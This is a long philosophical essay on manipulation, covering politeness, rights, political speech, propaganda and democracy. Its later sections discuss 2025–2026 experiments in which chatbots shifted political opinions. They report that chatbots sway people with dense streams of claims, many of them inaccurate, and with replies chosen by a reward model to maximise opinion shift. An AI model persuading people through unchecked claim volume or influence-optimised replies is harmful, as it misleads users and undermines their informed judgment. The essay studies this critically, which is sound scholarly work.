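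Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, makes a broader objection. He agrees that manipulators treat people like machines, but denies that this is always disrespectful, and argues that manipulation often serves politeness and privacy. Suppose a host notices that a guest has been crying, and sends the other guests to look at the garden so that nobody will ask about it. The host steers them without giving the real reason, out of respect for the guest who was crying. Renzo could deny that this is manipulation, since the other guests may have good reason to look at the garden. The example therefore counts more against the general idea that steering people is disrespectful than against Renzo's account.

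### Rights against other things

Sophie Gibert (2023) thinks manipulating people is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right they have against interference. On this reductive view, we should stop looking for something wrong with manipulation itself. She says that people sometimes call these rights "autonomy rights", but that they are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously (passage reproduced by the German sociology site Soziopolis).

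Gibert's argument relies on cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse, apparently without doing anything wrong. A sales assistant shows a customer the expensive suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A lawyer picks a charming family man as an expert witness. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, hoping he will take foolish risks. She thinks none of these acts is even pro tanto wrong. By contrast, a negotiator who brings up an embarrassing secret to make the other side too ashamed to bargain well has done something wrong.

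Parmer replies that people do object to such tactics. Referees can penalise rugby players for faking injuries, and American lawyers have a professional duty of candour towards the court. Even if the tactics are permissible, by taking part competitors may have given up their usual right not to be manipulated. Boxers are allowed to knock each other out, but that doesn't show that knocking people out is normally acceptable.

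Gibert asks why competitors would give up a right against some manipulative tactics but not others, such as using the embarrassing secret. Parmer answers that permission always has limits. Letting someone into your house doesn't give them permission to smash the furniture. The negotiator's victim may have given up the right to complain about manipulation, but he can still complain about the invasion of his privacy.

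This works well for sport, where the players know the rules and have agreed to compete. Parmer extends it to sales, where it is much less convincing. A customer who comes in for a tie has not obviously agreed to a contest, and may not know that seeing a high price first can make later prices seem low.

One of Gibert's own examples is also a problem for the reductive view. Molly and her friend Sue both like Tom, who is short. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have, and it would be odd to have a right against being misled but none against being manipulated. He adds that people constantly complain of being manipulated, and that Gibert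 needs to explain why they are all mistaken about what wronged them.

Gibert could answer that they are being imprecise, just as someone who says "he treated me badly" might mean that he broke a promise. That may be true of Tom, whose complaint is easy to restate. It is less convincing for Janice, whose father made her feel so guilty that she cancelled her holiday. He didn't lie to her or threaten her, and it is hard to name a right he infringed other than the one Gibert denies Janice has.

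### Whether manipulation is even typically bad

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen goes further than Gibert. He argues that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, because none of the features that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also argues that it isn't inherently bad. He calls it a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and overcome their inhibitions when rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. In his book he writes that manipulation is "not even typically bad", and that it seems typically bad only because the most extreme examples are bad.

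How far we should agree with Cohen depends on what he counts as manipulation. He includes all the things you do on an ordinary morning when you set your alarm clock ten minutes fast, choose clothes to impress the people you are meeting, tell your daughter she can prove she is grown up by dressing faster than you, and force a cheerful "Good morning!" for your grouchy landlord. If these examples are typical, manipulation is obviously not typically bad.

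But the same chapter uses smiling at a clerk and dressing up for a job interview as examples of influence that we would not normally call manipulation. Cohen can say that the same act looks manipulative under one description and not under another, which fits his view that manipulation has no sharp boundary. Still, a claim about what is typical depends on how many of these small acts we count as manipulation. On Noggle's definition, dressing well is manipulative only if you want to make a better impression than you think you deserve, so far fewer everyday acts count.

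His claim about pro tanto wrongness does not need such a broad definition. It needs only one clear case of manipulation with no moral cost, and a trap in a chess game is a good candidate. The player who sets it tries to give the opponent a false belief about the position, which is trickery on almost any account, but the player has nothing to apologise for. This counts against the view that manipulation always has a moral cost, but not against the view that it is presumptively wrong, since the opponent's agreement to play can override the presumption.

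### What an assessor has to find out

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that her running club will be disappointed if she misses training again. This is true, and the chatbot says it because guilt works on her. Even if this is manipulation, whether it was wrong depends on facts that the message doesn't contain.

She may have asked the chatbot last week to shame her into going. If she understood what she was asking for, she has little to complain about. But her permission would not cover the chatbot using the same guilt to stop her from cancelling her subscription.

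The stakes matter too. The pressure is easier to justify if her doctor has told her to exercise after a heart attack than if she is training for fun, and much harder to justify if she has an injured knee. Assessors should be careful, because Sunstein's point about outsiders applies to them as well. Sarah Skwire has criticised two economists, George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, for being too quick to infer manipulation from choices that they consider irrational. Skipping training may likewise look irrational to an assessor when the user has more important things to do.

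Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, and that these terms vary. A running coach may be entitled to use some guilt, but a shoe shop probably isn't. Greenspan also thinks that autonomy is less central in small-scale personal relationships, which may be why friends forgive tactics they would resent from a company. It is not obvious which kind of relationship a user has with a chatbot, since a company's chatbot may talk like a friend.

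The assessor also needs to know what else would have worked. If a plain reminder would have got her to training, the guilt was unnecessary. People with little power often have no such alternative. Greenspan notes that people have recommended manipulation to women who could not pursue their aims openly, and Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, writes that manipulation may be a prisoner's way of fighting back against a system that has taken away normal freedom. The company that runs the chatbot can't claim it had no alternative, because it could have had the chatbot send the reminder.

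## Manipulation in political speech

Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship. This is hard to apply to politics, where those terms are unusually loose. People expect candidates to stir up emotion, emphasise the facts that favour them and try to win. Churchill meant many of his wartime speeches to rouse his listeners, and Noggle finds it implausible to call them manipulative for that reason. If every departure from neutral reasoning were manipulation, nearly all political speech would be manipulative.

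Yet some emotional appeals in politics do strike people as manipulative. Two American advertisements are the usual examples. One, from 1964, showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and hinted that Barry Goldwater, who was running against Lyndon Johnson, was likely to start a nuclear war. The other, from 1988, attacked Michael Dukakis by featuring Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of murder who had committed further violent crimes while on leave from prison under a Massachusetts program when Dukakis was governor. The complaint about these advertisements must rest on something other than their use of fear or their open partisanship, since public warnings about smoking also play on fear and campaign posters are also openly partisan.

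The political theorist Nathaniel Klemp places "strategic persuasion" between ideal deliberation and manipulation. He thinks it has a legitimate place in politics, though deliberation is better. Most campaigning is probably strategic persuasion, but we still need to know how to distinguish it from manipulation.

### Rigging the situation

Some political manipulation doesn't involve persuading anyone. In 1986 the political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for "structuring the world so you can win". In one of his cases, the chairman of a flying club arranged the club's votes on which planes to lease so that his own preference would win.

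A simplified version shows how this can work. Suppose the club is choosing one plane from three, and its members fall into three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of the club's members prefer plane A to plane B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the club votes between two planes and then between the winner and the third, the plane the chairman holds back for the second vote always wins. To get A, he has the club vote between B and C first. B wins, then loses to A. Everyone has voted sincerely, and he hasn't changed anyone's mind.

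Riker saw nothing wrong with this, because the chairman could not have found a neutral order of voting and the members had no single collective preference for him to thwart. Noggle finds the argument less convincing when Riker applies it to electoral districts. Even if no map is uniquely correct, it does not follow that a map that shuts out a group of voters is as legitimate as one that represents them roughly in proportion to their numbers. The claim that nudges are acceptable because they are unavoidable has the same weakness, since having to choose does not excuse every choice.

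Noggle compares psychological manipulation to a trick and situational manipulation to a trap. A trap closes off options and often needs a trick to conceal it. Andrew Sabl argues that politicians can hide procedural manoeuvres by releasing huge amounts of obscure information, followed by a slanted explanation. Still, an investigator can often discover a trap from the rules and the order of the votes, whereas identifying a trick usually requires finding out what the speaker was thinking.

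### Giving people your own reasons

Keith Dowding approaches the problem from the other side, by describing persuasion that is clearly fair. As Noggle reports them, his conditions are roughly these:

1. The reasons that convince the speaker are the ones that convince the listener.
2. The speaker wants them to find the truth together, or to reach a real agreement, and is willing to change position if the other side has better arguments.
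3. If the speaker arouses an emotion, the same thing aroused it in the speaker.
4. The emotions that the speaker expresses are genuine.

A politician might fear immigration because immigrants may become citizens and vote for the other party. That politician would break the third condition by telling voters to fear immigrants as criminals. The conditions also distinguish frightening advertisements by whether their makers feel the fear themselves. The makers of the 1964 advertisement were manufacturing fear if they thought Goldwater was no more dangerous than Johnson, but not if they were afraid that he would start a nuclear war.

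Dowding offers these conditions as enough to rule out manipulation. They would be much too strict as requirements for all fair persuasion. Few candidates at a rally are willing to be talked out of their policies. An atheist who openly tells a church congregation that their own faith supports taking in refugees is not giving them the reasons that convinced her, but she isn't manipulating them either.

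Dozens of people may work on one advertisement, and Noggle asks whose attitudes would determine whether it is manipulative. The writer may believe the fear is warranted while the strategist does not.

### Covertly strategic speech

D'Ambrosio (2026), in *A theory of manipulative speech*, defines manipulative speech as speech that deliberately violates two norms of conversation, with the two violations working together. Both norms come from the work of the philosopher Paul Grice. Cooperativity requires speakers to contribute to a purpose they share with their audience, and Publicity requires them to be open about what they are doing.

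Suppose a candidate knows that the police are not investigating her opponent. She says in a debate, "My opponent has not been charged with any crime, at least so far." This is true, but listeners assume that she would not mention it unless it mattered, so they conclude that the police are investigating him.

The listeners want accurate information to help them choose. The speaker violates Cooperativity because she is willing to mislead them to get their votes. This would fail if she did it openly, because they reach the false conclusion only by assuming that she is trying to inform them. So she also violates Publicity by taking steps to seem helpful. She sounds scrupulously fair, and if a journalist challenges her, she can say that she was only being accurate. D'Ambrosio calls this combination "covertly strategic speech".

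Neither violation amounts to manipulation by itself. Two parties bargaining over a coalition may each want to gain at the other's expense, but both know it. Someone planning a surprise party hides what she is doing, but she isn't trying to gain at her friend's expense. The theory therefore counts a speaker in a hard-fought political contest as manipulative only if she also disguises the contest as help.

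A dog whistle is an expression that sounds innocent but carries a second message for some of its audience. US politicians, for example, have used "inner city" to convey a message about race. Philosophers disagree about how this works. *Propaganda*, a survey of the field by Quaranto and Jason Stanley, describes Stanley's view that the words themselves carry the second message alongside what the speaker openly asserts. Justin Khoo thinks the words only prompt listeners to draw conclusions from stereotypes they already hold. He points out that it is odd to say that John stopped smoking and then that he never smoked, but not odd to praise the welfare system and then reject every negative stereotype about poor Black people. Jennifer Saul argues that dog-whistling succeeds only when the audience doesn't consciously notice it.

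Suppose a candidate promises to "get tough on the inner city". One listener thinks of herself as fair-minded and wants to judge the policy on its merits, but the phrase makes her more hostile to Black residents without her noticing. The candidate has exploited her while seeming to discuss crime, so this is manipulative speech on D'Ambrosio's theory. Another listener recognises the racial message and welcomes it. The candidate is cooperating with him and hiding the message from everyone else. So the same words can manipulate one listener and not another. If Khoo is right, an investigator could not find the racial message in the words alone, and would have to know what the audience already believed.

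*Manipulative underspecification* (2025), an earlier paper by D'Ambrosio, describes a related tactic called "pied piping", in which the speaker leaves a remark's meaning open and settles it after seeing how people react. For example, a senator tells a rally that "something has to be done about the judges". He can later say he meant removing them if the crowd cheers, or hiring more clerks if the newspapers are outraged. Asking which he meant may be useless, because he may not have decided.

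The theory in D'Ambrosio's *Clouds and conceptual analysis* aims to capture many of the kinds of speech that people find manipulative, but not all manipulation, so the nagging teenager is not a serious counterexample. Manipulating people for their own good is a harder case, because it is unclear whether the speaker acts at the audience's expense.

### Selecting the truth

*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a conversation about abortion that raises that difficulty. Anna doesn't tell Bob facts about fetal development that would probably make him wary of her strong support for abortion rights.

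Breakey sets out five conditions for "rational manipulation". Anna is trying to persuade Bob of something. She sincerely believes that it is true and justified. She knows of accurate information that he might regard as important evidence against it. She deliberately leaves that information out because she fears it would mislead him. Finally, Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to do this.

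Suppose Anna is right about abortion. Bob then gains a true belief that he might not otherwise have had, so it is hard to say that she has harmed him. But he wanted to make up his own mind using everything he would consider relevant, and she has decided for him what he may consider. She also could not have told him her plan without spoiling it. Breakey adds that Bob's new belief is fragile, because he may abandon it, and stop trusting Anna, when he learns the facts she left out. On D'Ambrosio's theory, the verdict depends on whether frustrating Bob's wish to judge for himself counts as acting at his expense. It probably should, since that wish was why he had the conversation.

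Leaving things out is often fair. If Anna has ten minutes to speak, she could reasonably spend them on the arguments she considers most important. She could also put her best evidence first, or say nothing about facts she knows Bob already has. Limited time is a weaker excuse in a long discussion or a series of conversations, because at some point she will have had the chance to mention the facts that count against her case.

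The audience's expectations matter even more. Voters know that a party's spokesman is there to make the party's case, just as customers know that a salesperson wants a sale. They can allow for this and look for the other side elsewhere. In Breakey's view, such advocates still must not lie, but people do not expect them to volunteer evidence against their own case. Newspaper columnists are harder to classify. They may have an obvious political slant, but they do not have to defend a particular view, and fair-minded columnists discuss strong objections. A reader might reasonably take one for an honest guide. A chatbot that argues for one side in a referendum is in a similar position if its users see it as an adviser.

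But "expect" is ambiguous. Suppose a health minister has hidden bad hospital figures so often that everyone predicts the minister will do it again. On a literal reading of Breakey's last condition, hiding them next time would not be rational manipulation, and politicians could excuse themselves by being consistently evasive. It would be better to ask what the audience is entitled to expect. Voters are entitled to accurate figures from a minister reporting on hospitals, however little they trust the minister, but they are not entitled to a balanced survey from the same person at an election rally. (Breakey does allow that conduct outside the five conditions may still be wrong.)

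Some people defend selective silence by experts. Stephen John argues that scientists may have good reason to hide how science works, because many people have an idealised picture of it and lose confidence in sound findings, such as global warming, when they see normal scientific practice. Breakey replies that this treats people's beliefs as instruments, and that those who find out may trust scientists less. The reply seems right as a general rule, but it does not require a climate scientist to raise every popular doubt, because her audience has good reason to expect her to talk about science. Some listeners who cannot tell science from pseudoscience will still feel manipulated, which is a reason not to treat that feeling as proof of manipulation.

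### Propaganda and irrationality

Many writers define propaganda by its effect on reasoning. Quaranto and Stanley assume that it bypasses reason, and set out to explain how it can do this while looking reasonable. Their opening example is Frederick Hoffman's 1896 book about Black Americans, which is full of statistics. Hoffman blamed European immigrants' social problems on bad living conditions, but he ruled out that explanation for Black Americans and blamed their race instead. A reader who shared his prejudice could follow the figures without noticing his double standard.

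Stanley argues that propaganda typically uses a good ideal to serve a goal that conflicts with it, as when a government wages a war of conquest in the name of humanity. Flawed stereotypes keep the audience from noticing the conflict. Jacques Ellul, an influential theorist of propaganda, thought that even accurate facts and figures could influence people irrationally, because they forget the data and keep only an emotional impression.

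Hyska (2023), in *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda*, argues that irrationality is not the central feature of propaganda. President Hafiz al-Asad's government in Syria called him the country's "premier pharmacist" and credited him with 99.2 percent of the vote. According to the political scientist Lisa Wedeen, nobody believed these claims. But a government displays its power when it can fill the newspapers with absurdities and make people repeat them. Citizens who conclude that it could also crush them, or who decide to keep quiet, are responding sensibly to good evidence.

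Hyska's other counterexample comes from the anarchists' idea of "propaganda by the deed". In Berne in 1877, the police attacked demonstrators for displaying a red flag. The anarchist Paul Brousse thought Swiss workers learned from this that they were less free than they had supposed. Again, people learned something true from good evidence.

Defenders of the irrationality view could say they are defining a narrower and more useful concept. Hyska answers that this concept would not be very useful for political theory, because people can be irrational for reasons that have nothing to do with politics. She prefers theories that define propaganda by its effects on groups, such as organising people or breaking up their organisations.

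Her examples refute the claim that all propaganda exploits irrationality, but they do not show that manipulation can be equally open and rational. The Syrian government was intimidating people who understood what it was doing, and the demonstrators in Berne seem to have shown the workers something real. Both are better described as propaganda without manipulation. Hoffman's book may not be manipulative either, since on Noggle's trickery account a sincere racist who misleads his readers does not manipulate them.

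### What manipulation does to democracy

A democratic government's authority is supposed to come from its citizens' choices. If politicians manipulate those choices, voters may make bad decisions. Another objection, from the political theorist James Fishkin, is that manipulation is meant to "distort the public will for the sake of political advantage". Assaf Sharon goes further, arguing that manipulated opinions "express no independent will". On this view, a government that manipulates people into supporting a policy cannot cite their support as its mandate, even if the policy is good.

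Targeted messages may make this worse. William Gorton points out that journalists and fact-checkers lack the time to examine every message when campaigns send different ones to small groups of voters. Fishkin proposes more public deliberation as a remedy for manipulation. Sharon doubts this would be enough, because people may arrive with already manipulated opinions, and the discussion gives manipulators another opportunity.

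Terence Ball calls the claim that democracy is especially open to manipulation one of the "stock weapons" of its aristocratic opponents. Herodotus reported that Aristagoras failed to persuade the king of Sparta to help the Ionians against Persia but succeeded with the Athenians. Herodotus concluded that a crowd is easier to deceive than one man. Today people can use the same accusation to dismiss an election result they dislike without answering voters' reasons. Noggle notes that accusing the "mainstream media" of manipulation may also drive audiences towards more partisan outlets, which are less likely to expose manipulation by their own side.

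This is a good reason to be careful with the accusation, but not to give it up. Calling the Horton advertisement manipulative criticises the people who made it. It does not imply that everyone who voted against Dukakis was duped, since many may never have seen it, or may have voted on taxes or defence. Critics of political debate also don't have to assume that voters are foolish. Hyska cites work suggesting that opposing groups can drift apart even when all their members respond reasonably to the evidence they have. To discount anyone's vote, a critic would need evidence that the advertisement changed it, which the campaign's private memos, however damning, could not provide.

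## Whether fact-filled political persuasion by AI is manipulation

Researchers have tested whether chatbots can change people's political views in large experiments, comparing people who received a chatbot's arguments with similar people who did not. The chatbots changed opinions considerably, and they relied much more on factual claims than on flattery or fear. This resembles rational persuasion, but some of the claims were false, and there were more than anyone could check during the conversation.

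### The 2025 experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had UK adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. The study covers almost 77,000 survey responses and more than 91,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted seven rounds and nine minutes on average, and moved opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

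Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with an extra 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training a model receives after learning to predict text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different post-training differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained a "reward model", a second program that predicted how far each possible reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Post-training of this kind increased persuasiveness by up to 51%.

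The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers tested eight, and the most effective told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points produced by simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to fit its argument to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, was less effective than that simple instruction.

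The successful methods all had high information density, meaning many checkable claims per conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A fact-checking program, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate.

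Four of the comparisons show how persuasion and accuracy moved, in percentage points:

| Change to the chatbot | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model choosing the replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to make facts up | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

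The last row suggests that the falsehoods were a by-product of the search for more claims and did not themselves persuade. David Rand, a senior author, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*), "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The third row is mildly encouraging because training can make a chatbot more accurate without making it noticeably less persuasive.

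Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues published a companion study in *Nature* in which chatbots argued for candidates in real elections. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that more than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Waldron reports that the chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points, but study co-author Gabriela Czarnek gives 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

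Lin and colleagues also ran versions in which the chatbot could not cite facts. According to Czarnek, this cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. The chatbots rarely used anger, social pressure or direct appeals for a vote. In all three countries, chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. However, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that all the chatbots had instructions to stay factual.

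### Personalised messages

Tailoring political messages to each person added little to AI's persuasiveness in the *Science* experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than 1. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Many people had expected AI to persuade by tailoring. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, note that most scholars think tailoring works, though it can only work if people respond differently to the same message.

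These results matter here because exploiting a particular person's weaknesses is one of the most familiar forms of manipulation, and the chatbots do not seem to have depended on it. But the results do not rule out such exploitation. Knowing a voter's age and party is very different from knowing, as Iago does, what makes someone jealous. A chatbot without a profile can also respond to what the person says during the conversation, so even the "generic" versions were tailored to some extent.

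### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence on current models comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers told the AI systems to supply information, the instruction that had worked best in the earlier study. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

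AI beat the ordinary participants by 8.2 points, the tournament winners by 5.6 and the debaters by 4.6. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI average. Many of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

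The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length. It then tied with the coached debaters. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The limited version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and participants rated its arguments markedly lower. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims predicted them less well.

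This supports the idea that AI wins by providing more information, but it is not conclusive, because slowing the AI changed its speed, message length and number of claims together. The coached debaters also tied with the slower AI while making fewer than five claims per conversation, so something besides the number of claims must have helped them.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 Americans and found that telling the models to use information did not make them more persuasive overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from about 20 points to 11. When the researchers scored the conversations for ten strategies, citing sources and numbers had almost no relationship to opinion change. Urging people to take some action had the strongest relationship,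 though this may be partly because chatbots urged action when people already seemed to be agreeing. Using a lot of information seems to be a common way for models to persuade people, but not a universal one.

### From surveys to elections

Someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 after talking to a chatbot will almost certainly still vote for Trump, so a four-point shift in ratings is not a 4% shift in votes. Such a shift matters mainly for people who were close to undecided, though in a tight race there may be enough of them to change the result.

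The participants were also volunteers paid to have a conversation about politics. Rand told Waldron that getting people to engage with a chatbot at all is "a high bar to clear". During a campaign, voters can close the chat, and they also hear from the other side, from friends and from the news. Comparisons with advertising are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots raised support for one immigration policy by 20 points, while a real advocacy video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at most, and a campaign can show a video to millions of people who would never choose to debate a chatbot.

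The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in their 2026 study five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence, but neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later.

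The effect on elections could still be large. People may talk to chatbots many times before they vote, and studying single conversations reveals little about whether the effects add up. The experiments give good evidence that AI can change political opinions in a conversation, but much weaker evidence about how many votes it would change.

### Evidence or volume?

The hopeful reading is that people were responding to reasons. Taking away the facts removed most of the effect in Poland, which would be surprising if people had been swayed mainly by charm or pressure, though Chen and colleagues caution that a ban on facts may make a model worse in other ways too. Waldron describes another study in which AI arguments made people less inclined to believe conspiracy theories even if they thought the chatbot was a human expert, so the arguments seem to have mattered more than any special authority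 of AI. Learning a new relevant fact ought to change a person's mind a little, and learning twenty may reasonably change it more. Vargiu and Nai conclude from the experiments that "civility and facts still matter".

The worrying interpretation is that there were too many claims for participants to scrutinize. Thirty-seven claims in a 14-minute conversation is one every 23 seconds, and the listener has to read, think and type her own replies in that time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

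A person can reason well and still fail to notice a false claim. Most of us cannot check a figure for hospital waiting times from memory, and we would know very little if we never took anyone's word for such things. Treating the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong would be a worse mistake, because a chatbot can produce dozens of claims for either side of almost any political question. A listener who understood this could still learn from the individual facts, but she would give their number very little weight.

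Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a good case. Only the last explanation clearly supports the worry about manipulation. Researchers could test it by keeping the number of claims fixed and varying how relevant they are. If thirty trivial facts persuaded people as much as thirty important ones, it would be hard to argue that people were weighing reasons.

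Argyle observes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic persuasion works as it should only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. These chatbots gave information about only one position, and even a perfectly rational listener can end up further from the truth if someone else chooses which evidence she sees.

### One conversation, four accounts

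Suppose Ruth opposes a new tax on domestic flights, rating it 30 out of 100. She agrees to talk to an AI that she knows will try to change her mind. Over nine minutes, it politely makes 25 claims about emissions, ticket prices and railways. About ten of them are inaccurate, though she doesn't notice, and it mentions nothing that counts against the tax. Afterwards she rates the tax 41 and says that the facts persuaded her. The numbers in this example are close to those for the newer GPT-4o in the 2025 study.

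**Hidden influence.** Ruth knows that she is talking to an AI and knows its goal. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). But Ruth doesn't know that the AI was instructed to pile up factual claims, or that many of them are wrong. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that if hiding how a message was produced is enough to make it manipulative, then all undeclared AI influence is manipulative, however fair. This would include every AI conversation in the 2026 study, since the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

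On Susser and colleagues' narrower version, Ruth was manipulated if something exploited a weakness in her decision-making without her noticing. If the facts persuaded her, as she says, she knows what influenced her, and the true claims at least did not manipulate her. If the length of the list persuaded her, she is mistaken about her own reasons and may well have been manipulated. The answer therefore depends on what persuaded her, which Ruth herself may not know. The false claims would count as deception, and so as manipulation, only if someone meant to mislead her.

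On Noggle's trickery account, Ruth was manipulated only if someone was trying to put her into a faulty state of mind. The people who wrote the instructions were not trying to do that, since they asked for high-quality facts, and it is controversial whether the model can try to do anything. On this account, then, nobody manipulated her, even though she now believes about ten things that are false.

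One sentence in the system prompt could reverse this. In one version of the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told the model to use fabricated information. Its claims were only 2.5 points less likely to be accurate than those of the same model given the ordinary instruction to use facts (last row of the table). A reader with one transcript from each version could easily mix them up, even though only the model told to fabricate was a tool for trickery.

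A campaign that had seen the fact-checkers' results and used the chatbot anyway would be a harder case. It would expect voters to form false beliefs, but that would not be its aim. This is plainly reckless, but probably not manipulation on Noggle's account. The campaign would be manipulating voters if it meant the minor facts to distract them from an important one, even if every claim were true.

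Of these accounts, Klenk's indifference account most easily classifies Ruth's conversation as manipulation. The chatbot aims to influence her, and if its operator chose facts only because they persuade, the method was not chosen to reveal reasons to her. The reward model is an even clearer case, because it selects each reply by how far it is predicted to shift the listener's opinion. In 2024 Klenk described systems that optimise for influence in this way as a possible future use of generative AI, and researchers had built one by 2025.

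The verdict would be the same even if all 25 claims were true, but the operator's reason for using facts could change it. An environmental group might want voters to understand the case for the tax, and might stick to evidence even after learning that sentimental stories worked better. Its chatbot could then say the same things to Ruth without manipulating her. The account also seems to apply to many of the human debaters, whom the researchers paid according to how far they changed people's views. On this account, a debater who chose arguments purely to earn the bonus was manipulating the listener too. Some will think this is the right result, and others will take it as further evidence that the account is too broad.

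On Tarsney's account, the motives of the chatbot and its operator are irrelevant. We need to know what Ruth would think under semi-ideal conditions, which means after seeing all the public evidence and having enough time to consider it. The experiments measured opinions before and after a conversation, and sometimes months later, but the later surveys did not first give people the evidence on both sides. If an effect fades, people may have found better information or just forgotten the conversation.

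Even so, some conclusions are possible. Suppose Ruth's ratings of 30 and 41 are her estimates of the chance that the tax would cut emissions by a certain amount, and that a chatbot arguing the other way would have moved her from 30 to 25. The first chatbot brings her closer to her informed estimate only if that estimate is above 35.5, and the second only if it is below 27.5. The estimate cannot be both, so at least one of the chatbots leads her away from what she would believe if she were well informed, which makes it deceptive on Tarsney's definition. If her informed estimate were 33, both chatbots would be deceptive.

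Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot supporting one candidate or the other, so the chatbots pushed similar voters in opposite directions. If the conversations changed what voters believed about a policy in opposite directions, at least one side was deceptive on this definition, and would have been even if every claim had been true. If they also changed how people would vote, at least one side led people towards a choice they would not endorse, which is manipulation on the same definition. This standard is strict, and human campaigns would often fail it too. To find out which side was at fault, researchers would have to give participants the full case for both candidates, with time to study it, and then ask again about their beliefs and votes.

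## What is opaque in an AI system, and what follows for detection

We could discuss Ruth's conversation about the flight tax because we knew two things she didn't: what the operator had told the chatbot to do and how many of its claims were false. Many people think such ignorance is especially serious with AI, since even the engineers who build a language model can't fully explain how it arrives at a sentence. Whether this ignorance makes manipulation harder to detect depends on which facts people lack and whether they need those facts to judge if manipulation occurred.

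### Opaque to whom?

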